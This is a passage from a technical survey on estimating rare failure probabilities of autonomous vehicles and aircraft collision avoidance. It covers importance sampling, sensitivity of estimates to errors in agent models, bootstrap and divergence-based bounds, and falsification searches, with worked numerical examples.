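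Computing e^−cost is not a reliable way to estimate the failure probability. In this example, e^−11.25 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 12 times the true probability. In a system with many separate ways to fail, the same calculation could give a result that is far too low.

### Importance sampling

Random simulation would need about 95 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. It then weights each failing run by how much likelier the run is under the agent model p than under the proposal:

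$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ ends in a failure}\}$$

AST can help to choose the proposal. In the example, the tester can centre each disturbance at 1.5, its value in the most likely failure, and about half the runs then fail. A failing run whose disturbances add up to S has the weight exp(11.25 − 1.5S). A run with a sum of 15 counts as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of a failure, and a run with a sum of 17 as 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. With this proposal, about 540 runs give a relative error of 10%.

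Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that is possible under the model. Even when this condition is met, an estimate from a limited number of runs can be much too low. For example, a second agent might cause a different failure with probability 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the total to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. If the tester shifts only the first agent's disturbances, the second failure remains possible but appears about once in 260,000 runs. After 540 runs the estimate would almost certainly still be close to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, and its calculated error would look small. The probability estimate can therefore leave out a failure that the search also missed.

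### Recent estimators

Choosing a proposal by hand is hard when a run has hundreds of steps. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network that takes the current state and outputs the centre and spread of the distribution for the next disturbance. Their algorithm draws new runs using the network, keeps some by a rule that favours likely failures, and retrains the network on those. Early in training, when failures are scarce, near misses also get a little weight.

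They compared the method with random simulation and the cross-entropy method on four systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average relative error over ten estimates.

| System | Reference probability | Random simulation | Cross-entropy method | Neural-network proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
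| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled only one of these failures, and its estimates were about half the reference value. The reference values come from 10 million random runs, which produced about 200 failures for the pendulum, so its reference value has a relative sampling error of around 7%. This comparison therefore can't precisely measure the new method's 6% error.

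When each simulation takes a lot of computation, a tester can replace most of them with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts from a few simulations whether an input will cause a failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that chooses new simulations where the surrogate is uncertain, where it predicts the boundary between failure and success, and where it predicts likely failures. The method then applies importance sampling to the surrogate. One test case is a neural network that detects runways, with the aircraft's distance and glide slope angle as inputs. The researchers reported that the method was supplementing the certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

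A surrogate adds its own prediction errors, but it lets the tester study some errors in the agent model without new simulations. The tester can change the assumed frequency of each input and recalculate the probability of failure. The result is less reliable for inputs that were unlikely under the original model, because the method will have simulated few of them.

A third approach works backwards from failures. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, calculate the failure probability v(s) from each traffic situation s. It is 1 in a collision, 0 in a run that has ended safely, and otherwise

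$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s'),$$

where s′ is the situation that follows disturbance x. This needs a table of all situations. With 900 states per vehicle, two vehicles already have 810,000 combinations. For five vehicles, the researchers solve the problem for each pair and train a neural network to combine the answers.

All three methods take the disturbance probabilities as given. In the driving study, another car has a 0.001 probability of accelerating sharply in each 0.18-second step and the same probability of braking sharply, so each happens about once every three minutes. Corso and colleagues write that driving data should determine such probabilities, and that they chose simple values because they had no data. A more efficient estimator would calculate the consequences of those values more precisely but would not correct errors in them.

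### The same path with 37 times the probability

If the real standard deviation of each disturbance in the ten-step example is 1.2 instead of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 3.79 and the failure probability is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 37 times the modelled value. The most likely failing path is still a disturbance of 1.5 at every step, so the error can't be detected from the reported path.

Running more simulations doesn't reveal the error in the agent model either. A million importance-sampling runs would reduce the sampling error to about 0.2%, but the estimate would converge to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the real probability.

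A small correlation between steps has almost the same effect. In a first-order autoregressive model, each disturbance is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. If this fraction is 0.2 and each disturbance still has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the sum rises from 10 to 14.4, and the failure probability is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. The most likely path changes slightly, from 1.5 at every step to about 1.3 at the first and last steps and 1.6 in the middle.

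A histogram of single disturbances would show an error in the standard deviation but not the correlation, because correlated disturbances still follow the modelled bell curve individually. To find the correlation, the tester has to compare successive steps or the sums over whole runs.

### When the ranking changes

The second agent's failure has a cost of 10 and the first agent's has a cost of 11.25, so AST ranks the second agent's failure first. If the first agent's disturbances have standard deviation σ instead of 1, the cost of its failure becomes 11.25/σ². This equals 10 when σ is about 1.06, so an error of about 6% in the first agent's standard deviation is enough to reverse the ranking.

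This comparison assumes that both paths have the same length and that both scores include both agents' disturbances. The first agent's wider bell curve then lowers the peak density by the same factor in both scores, so the reduction cancels.

The same calculation works for any two failures whose costs depend on different agents' bell curves. If the costs are c₁ and c₂, with c₁ the larger, the order reverses when the real standard deviation behind the first failure is more than √(c₁/c₂) times the modelled one. A ranking can therefore survive considerable model error when the costs are far apart. If the second agent's failure had cost 5, for example, the order would reverse only if the first agent's real standard deviation were at least 50% larger than the modelled one.

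The ranking matters because engineers may use it to decide what to repair. Under the model, the second agent causes 79% of all failures. If the first agent's real standard deviation is 1.2, the second agent causes 9%. Engineers who repaired only the top-ranked failure would then remove 9% of the real failures.

### Calculating the sensitivity

Testers usually don't know how wrong a parameter is, but they can calculate how much an error would matter. If θ is a parameter of the agent model and F is the set of failing paths, the failure probability is

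$$P(\theta) = \int_F p_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

The set F depends on the system under test and the simulator, so it stays the same when θ changes. The derivative of a density equals the density times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

$$\frac{dP}{d\theta} = \int_F p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\,dx.$$

Dividing both sides by P turns the right-hand side into an average over failures:

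$$\frac{d\log P}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\;\middle|\;x \in F\right]$$

Statisticians call the quantity inside the brackets the score. The relative change in the failure probability per unit change in the parameter is thus the mean score over the failures. In the example, with σ as the parameter, the score at σ = 1 is the sum of the squared disturbances minus 10. It averages zero over all runs but 23.4 over failing runs, so a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 23%. By exact calculation, the probability rises by 26% if the real value is 1% higher and falls by 21% if it is 1% lower.

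The formula is accurate only for small errors. Extending it linearly to a 20% error gives a probability 5.7 times the original, but the true probability is 37 times the original. For large errors, the tester has to recalculate the probability with the new parameter.

The probability of a rarer failure is more sensitive to errors in the agent model. In this example, the mean score is roughly twice the cost of the most likely path, plus one. A 1% error in the standard deviation changes the probability of a similar failure by about 10% if that probability is 10⁻³, and by about 37% if it is 10⁻⁹. The systems that are hardest to test by random simulation therefore also need the most accurate agent models.

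The formula needs no extra simulations. After importance sampling, the tester averages the scores of the failing runs, using the same weights as before:

$$\frac{d\log P}{d\theta} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \in F} w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i \in F} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \quad s_i = \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

Some methods sample failures in proportion to their likelihood, so a simple average of the samples' scores is enough. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the density to move from one failing path to the next and so needs a simulator that can calculate that slope. The samples could show which assumptions the failure probability depends on, though they don't give the probability itself. In the paper's pedestrian scenario, the researchers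 set the variance of the pedestrian's acceleration by hand, at 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Comparing the mean scores for these two variances would show which one most needs measuring.

A tester can check a parameter that the model leaves out if the model is a special case of a larger one that includes the parameter. For example, the independent model is an autoregressive model with a correlation of zero. The score for the correlation is the sum of the products of successive disturbances. This sum averages 21 over the failures, so a correlation of 0.01 would raise the failure probability by about 21%. The tester should therefore measure the correlation before trusting the estimate.

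Errors in the frequency of a named behaviour often matter less than errors in the width of a bell curve, whose tail thins out so quickly that a small error in width has a large effect. If the parameter is the logarithm of a rare event's probability, the mean score is close to the average number of times the event occurs in a failing run. For example, if failures contain two sudden accelerations on average, a 1% error in how often drivers accelerate suddenly changes the failure probability by about 2%.

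### Uncertainty from limited data

Even a model of the right form has parameters that the modeller estimated from a finite number of recordings. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, split the variance of an estimated failure probability into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \text{Var}_{\hat\theta}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat P \mid \hat\theta]\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta}\left[\text{Var}(\hat P \mid \hat\theta)\right]$$

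Here θ̂ is the parameter estimated from the recordings. The first part is input uncertainty, which comes from the limited recordings. The second is the sampling error of the simulation, which is the only part that extra runs shrink.

To measure the first part, Huang and colleagues use the bootstrap, a method that imitates the collection of new data. A tester who follows it

1. draws a new dataset of the same size from the recordings, with some recordings appearing several times and others not at all;
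2. fits the agent model to this dataset;
3. calculates the failure probability under the refitted model;
4. repeats these steps hundreds of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Normally, the third step would need a new set of simulations for each refitted model. The researchers reuse the original runs instead. Whether a given run ends in a failure doesn't depend on how probable the run is, so only the weights need to change. For the b-th refitted model, with parameter θ_b, the estimate is

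$$\hat P_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i \mid \theta_b)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ ends in a failure}\}.$$

They first tried the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from samples of various sizes and checked how often the resulting 95% interval contained the true probability.

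| Data points used to fit the model | Interval with sampling error only | Interval with input uncertainty | Average width of the second interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

An interval that includes only sampling error is narrow but usually misses the true probability. The bootstrap interval is reliable, but with 100 data points its average width is about 46 times the probability itself.

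They also estimated how often an automated car would crash when another car changes lanes in front of it. They fitted the starting distance and time to collision to 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 m/s. Including input uncertainty made the upper limit on the crash probability roughly 1.5 times as high as with sampling error alone.

The method assumes that the chosen family of distributions contains the true one. In the lane-change study, the inverse distance and inverse time to collision both had to follow exponential distributions. If their real tails have a different shape, the bootstrap refits the same wrong shape each time, and the interval can miss the real probability even with many recordings. The recordings must also represent the traffic the car will meet. If many of them come from the same drivers, the tester should resample by driver, keeping each driver's recordings together,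 or the interval will be too narrow.

AST paths can be much longer than the lane-change inputs. Small differences then multiply over many steps in the new weights, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Huang and colleagues regard very large weights as a sign that the data don't determine the model well enough. The tester can also run new simulations for some of the refitted models to check the result.

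In the ten-step example, with 1,000 independent recorded disturbances, the 95% range for the standard deviation is about 4.4% either side of the estimate. The failure probability could then be anywhere between 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, an eightfold range.

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of a particular event. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) estimate accident probabilities from the rates at which cars switch between states, such as fast driving and braking. They counted 2,870 cases in which a car driving fast between intersections began to brake, but only two in which a car driving fast through an intersection did so. They estimate the second rate at 1,800 per hour. If the waiting times are exponential, as they assume, the 95% range from two observations is about 220 to 5,000 per hour. An accident probability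 proportional to this rate would be uncertain by the same factor of 23.

### Errors of unknown form

The sensitivity formula and the bootstrap both need a list of parameters that might be wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes it possible to bound the effect of any error, whatever its form. From the true distribution of runs to the model, the divergence is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}\right].$$

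It is the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood for a real run falls short of a perfect model's. Sorting the runs into failures and successes discards information, so the divergence between the two failure probabilities cannot exceed D:

$$P_{\text{true}}\log\frac{P_{\text{true}}}{P_{\text{model}}} + (1-P_{\text{true}})\log\frac{1-P_{\text{true}}}{1-P_{\text{model}}} \le D$$

A divergence of 0.01 would be an excellent result for a traffic model. But if the modelled failure probability is 10⁻⁶, the inequality still allows the real probability to be anywhere from zero to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, which is 1,600 times the modelled value.

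The divergence covers the whole run, so small errors add up. A divergence of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.01 over ten steps but 0.08 over 80, which raises the upper limit to about 1%. If the model gives zero probability to something people do, the divergence is infinite and the inequality sets no upper limit.

The upper limit is a worst case because it assumes that the whole error goes into making failures more common. The model would have to get the share of runs that fail wrong, but every relative probability right among failing runs and among safe runs. Real errors also affect ordinary behaviour, such as the exact speed at which people cruise, and much of that effect has little to do with whether the tested system fails.

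The limit can be loose, as the ten-step example shows. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, the divergence is 0.38, and the inequality limits the failure probability to at most 3.9%. The real value is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times lower. With the correlation of 0.2, the divergence is only 0.18, yet the failure probability is almost the same. The size of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to how much an error changes the failure probability.

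A tester also can't measure D directly, because nobody knows what a perfect model would score. If another model scores 0.05 higher per run on enough held-out data, D is at least about 0.05 and could be much larger. The inequality is therefore most useful as a warning that a good average likelihood alone can't support a claim about a rare failure.

### An upper bound from measured components

Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, calculate an upper bound from measurements. Their method is for cases where engineers have tested each component of a system but not the complete system. It uses a simulation model and a set of real inputs and outputs for each component.

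The method first measures how far the simulated inputs may differ from real ones. At the first component, it searches for the weights on the real measurements that move the output as far as possible from the simulated output while keeping the input within the allowed difference. The largest difference in the output then becomes the allowed difference at the input of the next component. After the last component, the method finds the largest failure probability compatible with the accumulated difference.

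Reeb and colleagues tested this on eight benchmark problems and set the failure threshold so that the true failure probability was always 1%. They compared their bound with a standard 95% upper limit calculated from the simulation's failures, and with a limit that used a second simulation model to estimate the error of the first. The table shows how often each upper limit fell below 1% and was therefore wrong.

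| Condition | Discrepancy bound | Limit from the simulation alone | Limit using a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model and inputs | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inaccurate model | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Inaccurate inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Both inaccurate | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

The discrepancy bound was wrong in only two of 160 runs, but it was sometimes far above the true probability. When that probability was 1%, the bound's average value ranged from 1.1% on one problem to 93% on another. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds are higher than safety applications normally require, and suggest using them as a check before expensive real-world tests.

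The guarantee depends on measurements that cover all the inputs a component can receive in use. If nobody has measured how drivers respond to a very abrupt stop, the calculation cannot include that response, whatever weights are chosen. The implementation also handles only about 1,000 measurements per component, which is very few for behaviour that occurs once in a million encounters.

Reeb and colleagues' method passes differences only forward from one component to the next, which is a further obstacle for AST because cars and drivers react to each other continuously. They leave such feedback loops to future work. A tester could use the current method for a pedestrian who ignores the car, but not for a driver who responds to the car's braking.

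### ACAS X on three sets of encounters

Lee and colleagues cite MIT Lincoln Laboratory's estimates of the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, which were made using several encounter sets. Comparing the estimates shows how much the probability depends on the choice of encounters. They are for a later version of ACAS X than the prototypes Lee and colleagues stress-tested.

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
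|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 54% |

The highest ACAS X rate is 107 times the lowest. If the rates are simple counts, each of the three is based on at least 1,900 or so near mid-air collisions with ACAS X, so its sampling error is at most about 3%, too small to explain the gap.

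Encounter sets differ in purpose, so the gap doesn't show that any of the sets is wrong. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) uses LLCEM, which comes from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, alongside a set that tests whether collision avoidance works for a hovering aircraft. A set that concentrates on difficult encounters should produce a higher failure rate than one that represents everyday traffic.

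Each rate is the probability of a near mid-air collision given an encounter from that set. To get a rate per flight hour, a tester also needs to know how often such encounters happen. Converting that to a rate of actual collisions requires the fraction of near mid-air collisions that are actual collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports an estimate of less than one in ten.

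Compared with TCAS, ACAS X reduces the probability of a near mid-air collision by between 17% and 54%. This reduction varies much less than the rates themselves, which differ by a factor of about 100. Aviation regulators already use a similar relative measure, the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system in use divided by the probability without one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes it as an internationally accepted safety metric.

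The ten-step example shows why the ratio of two failure probabilities can be less sensitive to model error than the probabilities themselves. If an improved system fails only when the disturbances add up to at least 15.5, its failure probability under the model is 55% lower than the original's. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, both systems fail about 40 times as often as the model predicts, but the improved one still fails 43% less often than the original. The model underestimates both probabilities by similar factors, so most of the error cancels in the ratio.

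As with the differential stress tests of ACAS X and TCAS, this works only if both systems are vulnerable to similar behaviour. Agreement between the three sets is weak evidence of that, because they vary the aircraft's positions and flight paths but not necessarily how pilots respond to advisories. An error in the pilot model could therefore favour the same system in all three.

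## Testing with altered and widened agent models

Sensitivity calculations and measured bounds can't account for behaviour that the agent model leaves out and nobody has recorded. A simple formula shows how much such behaviour could matter. Let e be the share of real encounters in which someone behaves in a way the model omits. Then

$$P_{\text{real}} = (1-e)\,f_{\text{in}} + e\,f_{\text{out}},$$

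where f_in is the failure rate in the encounters the model covers and f_out is the rate in those it omits. Suppose f_in is 10⁻⁶, the model omits one encounter in 10,000, and the system fails in one in 100 of those. The omitted encounters add 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, which doubles the total. If the system failed in all of them, the total would be about 100 times the simulated rate.

Running more simulations improves only the estimate of f_in. Wang and colleagues needed 707 million runs to estimate the failure rate of their rarest intersection scenario at 1.45 × 10⁻⁶, with a sampling error of about 3%. In every run, the other car follows the Intelligent Driver Model within its lane, and only its starting state, its route and one exponent in the formula vary. A driver swerving out of the lane would count toward e, and these runs provide no information about e.

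### Forced tests and data

A tester can estimate f_out with forced tests, which make another agent behave in a way the model omits. For ACAS X, this could mean simulating pilots who ignore every advisory and counting the near mid-air collisions.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, separate the problem in a similar way. They train a neural network on earlier, weaker versions of a system to predict how likely the system is to fail from a given start, then test the starts it rates most dangerous. In a driving simulator, this method found a crash after a median of 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The method takes the frequency of each start as given.

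Testers tend to choose hard cases, so the share of forced tests that fail may not equal f_out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sorts cut-ins by how hard the tested car must brake, using 11,701 recorded cut-ins to set the levels. It leaves out cases that need harder braking than any recorded driver managed and samples the most dangerous of the rest more densely. To estimate f_out from these tests, a tester would have to weight the results by how often each case occurs. The procedure runs each case only three times, so a car that crashes in 5% of attempts at a case would pass it about 86% of the time.

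Only data can show how large e is. If n independent encounters contain no omitted behaviour, the 95% upper limit on e is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the omitted part of the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, a tester needs about 30,000 such encounters if the system fails in 1% of omitted cases, but about three million if it always fails. Forced tests can thus greatly reduce the data needed.

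Each kind of behaviour that the model omits needs a separate term, with its own frequency and failure rate. Testers cannot force a behaviour that nobody has thought of, so the safe assumption is that the system always fails when one occurs. They can look for such behaviours in recorded encounters to which the model assigns a negligible probability density.

Testers can also change the agent model itself. The following methods run from small changes to abandoning probabilities altogether.

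| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the parameters | Results for the tested values only | A search for each setting | All settings share the same formula |
| Use several models | A failure found in all of them does not depend on a quirk of one | Building and checking each model | The models share a mistake |
| Mix in broad behaviour | Everything in the broad part has a minimum probability | Reviewing many odd failures | Random movements rarely resemble human errors |
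| Take the worst nearby model | An upper limit for every model within the set distance | Finding how close each run is to failing | The distance is too small, or the limit is too high to be useful |
| Drop likelihood | Each reported failure can happen in the simulator | Reviewing many irrelevant failures | The results contain no frequencies |
| Check all behaviour within limits | No failure within the limits, if the proof succeeds | A mathematical model of the system and heavy computation | People exceed the limits |

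### Varying the parameters

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) shows how much a single parameter can matter. It simulates a human driver following a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes. The share of recorded starting scenes that led to a collision was 0.03% with an instant reaction, 0.92% with a reaction time of half a second, and above 8% with one second. These percentages are not crash rates on the road.

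With ten parameters and three values for each, testing every combination takes 59,049 searches. Changing one parameter at a time takes only 21, but misses failures that require two changes together, such as a slow reaction and a short following distance. A tester can reduce the work by starting with the parameters that have the largest sensitivity scores.

The shape of a distribution is also open to change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, train a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration. They then measure how many predicted standard deviations z separate the real acceleration from the mean, and fit the curve

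$$P(|z| > c) = \left(1 + \frac{c}{a}\right)^{1/k},$$

where a sets the scale and k is negative. At one German motorway site, a is 2.21 and k is −0.223, so about 0.5% of accelerations lie more than five standard deviations from the prediction. Under a Gaussian, the share would be about 6 in 10 million.

Replacing the Gaussian with this curve changes how AST ranks failures. For example, one path might have ten disturbances of one standard deviation, and another might have one disturbance of five standard deviations and nine of zero. Under the Gaussian, their log-likelihoods are 5 and 12.5 lower than an undisturbed path's, so the path with ten small disturbances ranks higher. Under the power law, they are about 20.5 and 6.5 lower, so the path with one large disturbance ranks higher. A search with the heavier tail is therefore more likely to report sudden braking than a slow drift.

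Chen and colleagues find that the Gaussian understates the probability of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000, averaged over their datasets. They also report that traffic simulated with the power law crashes at rates consistent with real statistics. But some of the heavy tail probably comes from the neural network. For one set of automated vehicles, the fitted curve puts 21% of accelerations beyond five predicted standard deviations. With correct standard deviations, no distribution could put more than 4% there. The network must have predicted too narrow a spread for these vehicles, which makes ordinary accelerations look extreme. Before widening a tail, a tester should check that the predicted standard deviations match the data.

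### Repeating the search with other models

A failure that appears under several independently built models is less likely to come from a defect in one of them. The tester runs a separate search with each model and compares the types of failure. A failure path found with one model often cannot be replayed in another, because the other agents react differently.

Changing only the pedestrian model can greatly change the collision rate. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares two pedestrian models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's default pedestrian was in a collision in 23.3% of crossing attempts. The human-like pedestrian was in a collision in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts, reached the other side in 82.3% and did not cross in 10.2%. Both collision rates are higher than in real traffic, so their average would overestimate the real rate and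 the range between them would not include it.

Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share an important assumption. The remote-driving simulation used two models of the following driver. One was the Intelligent Driver Model with an added reaction time, and the other braked as hard as possible after the same delay. With a delay of one second, their collision rates were 8.74% and 8.06%. Changing the braking rule made little difference, but both rates would be wrong if real drivers took longer to react, and adding more braking rules with the same delay would not fix that.

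A search can also miss a failure that is possible under every model. If each search has an 80% chance of finding it, five searches will all find it only 33% of the time. Other failures may appear under only one model. For instance, a failure caused by inattention may appear only under the model that simulates attention, and that model may be the most realistic. A tester should therefore investigate failures that persist across models early, but should not discard the others.

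### Mixing in broad random behaviour

A tester who suspects omissions but has no second model can add a broad distribution b to the original model p:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(x) + \varepsilon\,b(x)$$

Here ε is the share of the mixture given to broad behaviour. Suppose the original model gives a driver's acceleration a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² then has a density of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If ε = 0.01 and the broad behaviour is uniform between −10 and 5 m/s², the density rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The log-likelihood rises from −33 to −7, so AST can find failures that need such braking with a much smaller penalty.

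Uniform noise makes a simulated driver jerk about, whereas real drivers make errors such as missing a red light or failing to notice a cyclist. A better broad component consists of errors like these, such as ignoring one nearby vehicle for several seconds. The tester can vary which vehicle the driver ignores and for how long. As with other lasting behaviour, the simulation should decide once per encounter, not at every step, whether a driver makes such an error.

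Testers should not report a single failure probability from the mixture unless data support the value of ε. If ε is 1% and the system fails in 1% of broad encounters, the broad part adds 10⁻⁴ to the total. If the failure rate in ordinary encounters were 10⁻⁶, the broad part would be about 100 times larger than the ordinary part, and the total would be almost proportional to ε, a number the tester chose. Reporting the two failure rates separately avoids this, and anyone who later measures ε can combine them.

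In importance sampling, mixing a share ε of the original model into the proposal ensures that every failure possible under that model can be sampled and that no weight exceeds 1/ε. It doesn't add omitted behaviour to the estimate, because behaviour with zero probability under the original model has a weight of zero.

### The worst model within a set distance

Instead of choosing an alternative model, a tester can calculate the highest failure probability that any model close to the fitted one would give. If P₀ is the fitted model, F the set of failing paths and δ the largest distance allowed, this is

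$$p^* = \sup_{P:\; W(P_0,P)\,\le\,\delta} P(x \in F).$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far runs from one model would have to move to become runs from the other. The version used here is the square root of the average squared movement. Moving one run in 10,000 by one standard deviation and leaving the rest alone gives a distance of 0.01. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, W can stay finite when people do something that the fitted model gives zero probability.

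Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use an existing theorem to calculate p* from the fitted model alone. Let d(x) be the smallest change in disturbances that would turn run x into a failure. Then

$$p^* = P_0\big(d(x) \le u\big), \quad \text{where } u \text{ solves } \; \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[d(x)^2\,\mathbb{1}\{d(x)\le u\}\right] = \delta^2.$$

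In the worst model, the nearest misses become failures and all other runs stay as they were.

In the earlier example with ten disturbances, the system fails if they add up to at least 15, which has a probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. With δ = 0.01, u is about 1.1, and every run with a sum of at least about 11.6 counts as a failure. The upper limit is then about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 120 times the modelled probability.

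A distance of 0.01 is still too small to include a realistic error. If the real standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the real distribution lies at a distance of 0.63. A tester who sets δ to 0.63 gets an upper limit of about 5% on the failure probability, although the real probability would be only 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The limit also falls slowly as the system improves. Ahn and colleagues prove that, as failures become rarer, it falls no faster than δ²/r², where r is the distance from an undisturbed run to the nearest failure. If engineers improved the example system until its modelled failure probability was 10⁻²⁰ (an r of about 9.3), the upper limit with δ = 0.01 would still be at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. At that point the limit depends almost entirely on δ, so the tester can lower it much further only by justifying a smaller δ.

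Showing that takes a lot of data. With ten disturbances and no assumptions about the shape of the real distribution, the distance between that distribution and the recorded data shrinks roughly as n^(−1/10), where n is the number of recordings. Halving the distance therefore takes about 1,000 times as many recordings.

In some cases, Ahn and colleagues' sampling method needs little computing time for the calculation. In a two-dimensional test, its estimates had about 221,000 times less variance than those from random simulation with the same number of samples. The method assumes Gaussian disturbances and a convex set of failures, meaning that any weighted average of two failing paths also fails. A pendulum that can fall to the left or the right breaks the convexity assumption, because the average of two opposite falls may not be a fall. For driving software, the tester would also have to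 search around each run to find d(x).

Other researchers use similar limits while a system is operating. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a controller follow its usual plan until it must switch to a certified backup. They simulate different switching times and compare the measured failure rates with a threshold that allows for a Wasserstein error. The calculation searches over only one number, the switching time. They tested the method on a simple vehicle model, a racing car and a fighter jet.

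The choice of distance determines which errors the limit covers. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) handles disturbances missing from the model separately from wrong probabilities for disturbances it includes. For wrong probabilities, it uses the Gelbrich distance, which compares only means and covariances, so two distributions can match exactly by this measure and still have very different tails. In the ten-step example, the failure probability could be as high as 4.3% even if the means and covariances matched exactly.

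### Searching without likelihood

Because falsification ignores probability, each failure it returns is a fact about the simulator, however poor the agent model's probabilities are.

Engineers do most of the work after the tests, when they sort the results. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that varies the behaviour of surrounding vehicles. Those vehicles caused 151 of the accidents, leaving engineers 41 to investigate. The results can also contain many repeats. DoppelTest, another scenario generator, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect the tested car.

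Some generators create collisions that look wrong in the moments before impact, even when the impact itself is plausible. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which imitates how people respond before a crash. In its comparison, vehicles from two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, showed little emergency reaction just before impact. CrashSim's developers made this comparison themselves, but a tester can easily check for the same fault by plotting each vehicle's acceleration over the last few seconds.

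There are options between AST and pure falsification. Corso and colleagues describe a search that minimises

$$c'(x) = c(x) - \lambda\,p(x),$$

where c(x) is lower for more dangerous runs and λ sets the importance of likelihood. With λ at zero, the search is pure falsification. Path densities can be as small as 10⁻¹⁸, so in practice the logarithm of p(x) is easier to balance against c(x). A tester can also penalise other vehicles for breaking traffic laws, which keeps their behaviour reasonable without any estimate of its frequency. But a search that never lets them break the law can't show how the system copes with people who do.

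Researchers disagree about whether likelihood should guide the search at all. Those in favour argue that almost any system fails if the other agents behave badly enough, and that engineers have limited time. Changing a design to handle an absurd scenario can also do harm. For example, ACAS X would have to issue more alerts in ordinary flights to prevent collisions that depend on very rare manoeuvres.

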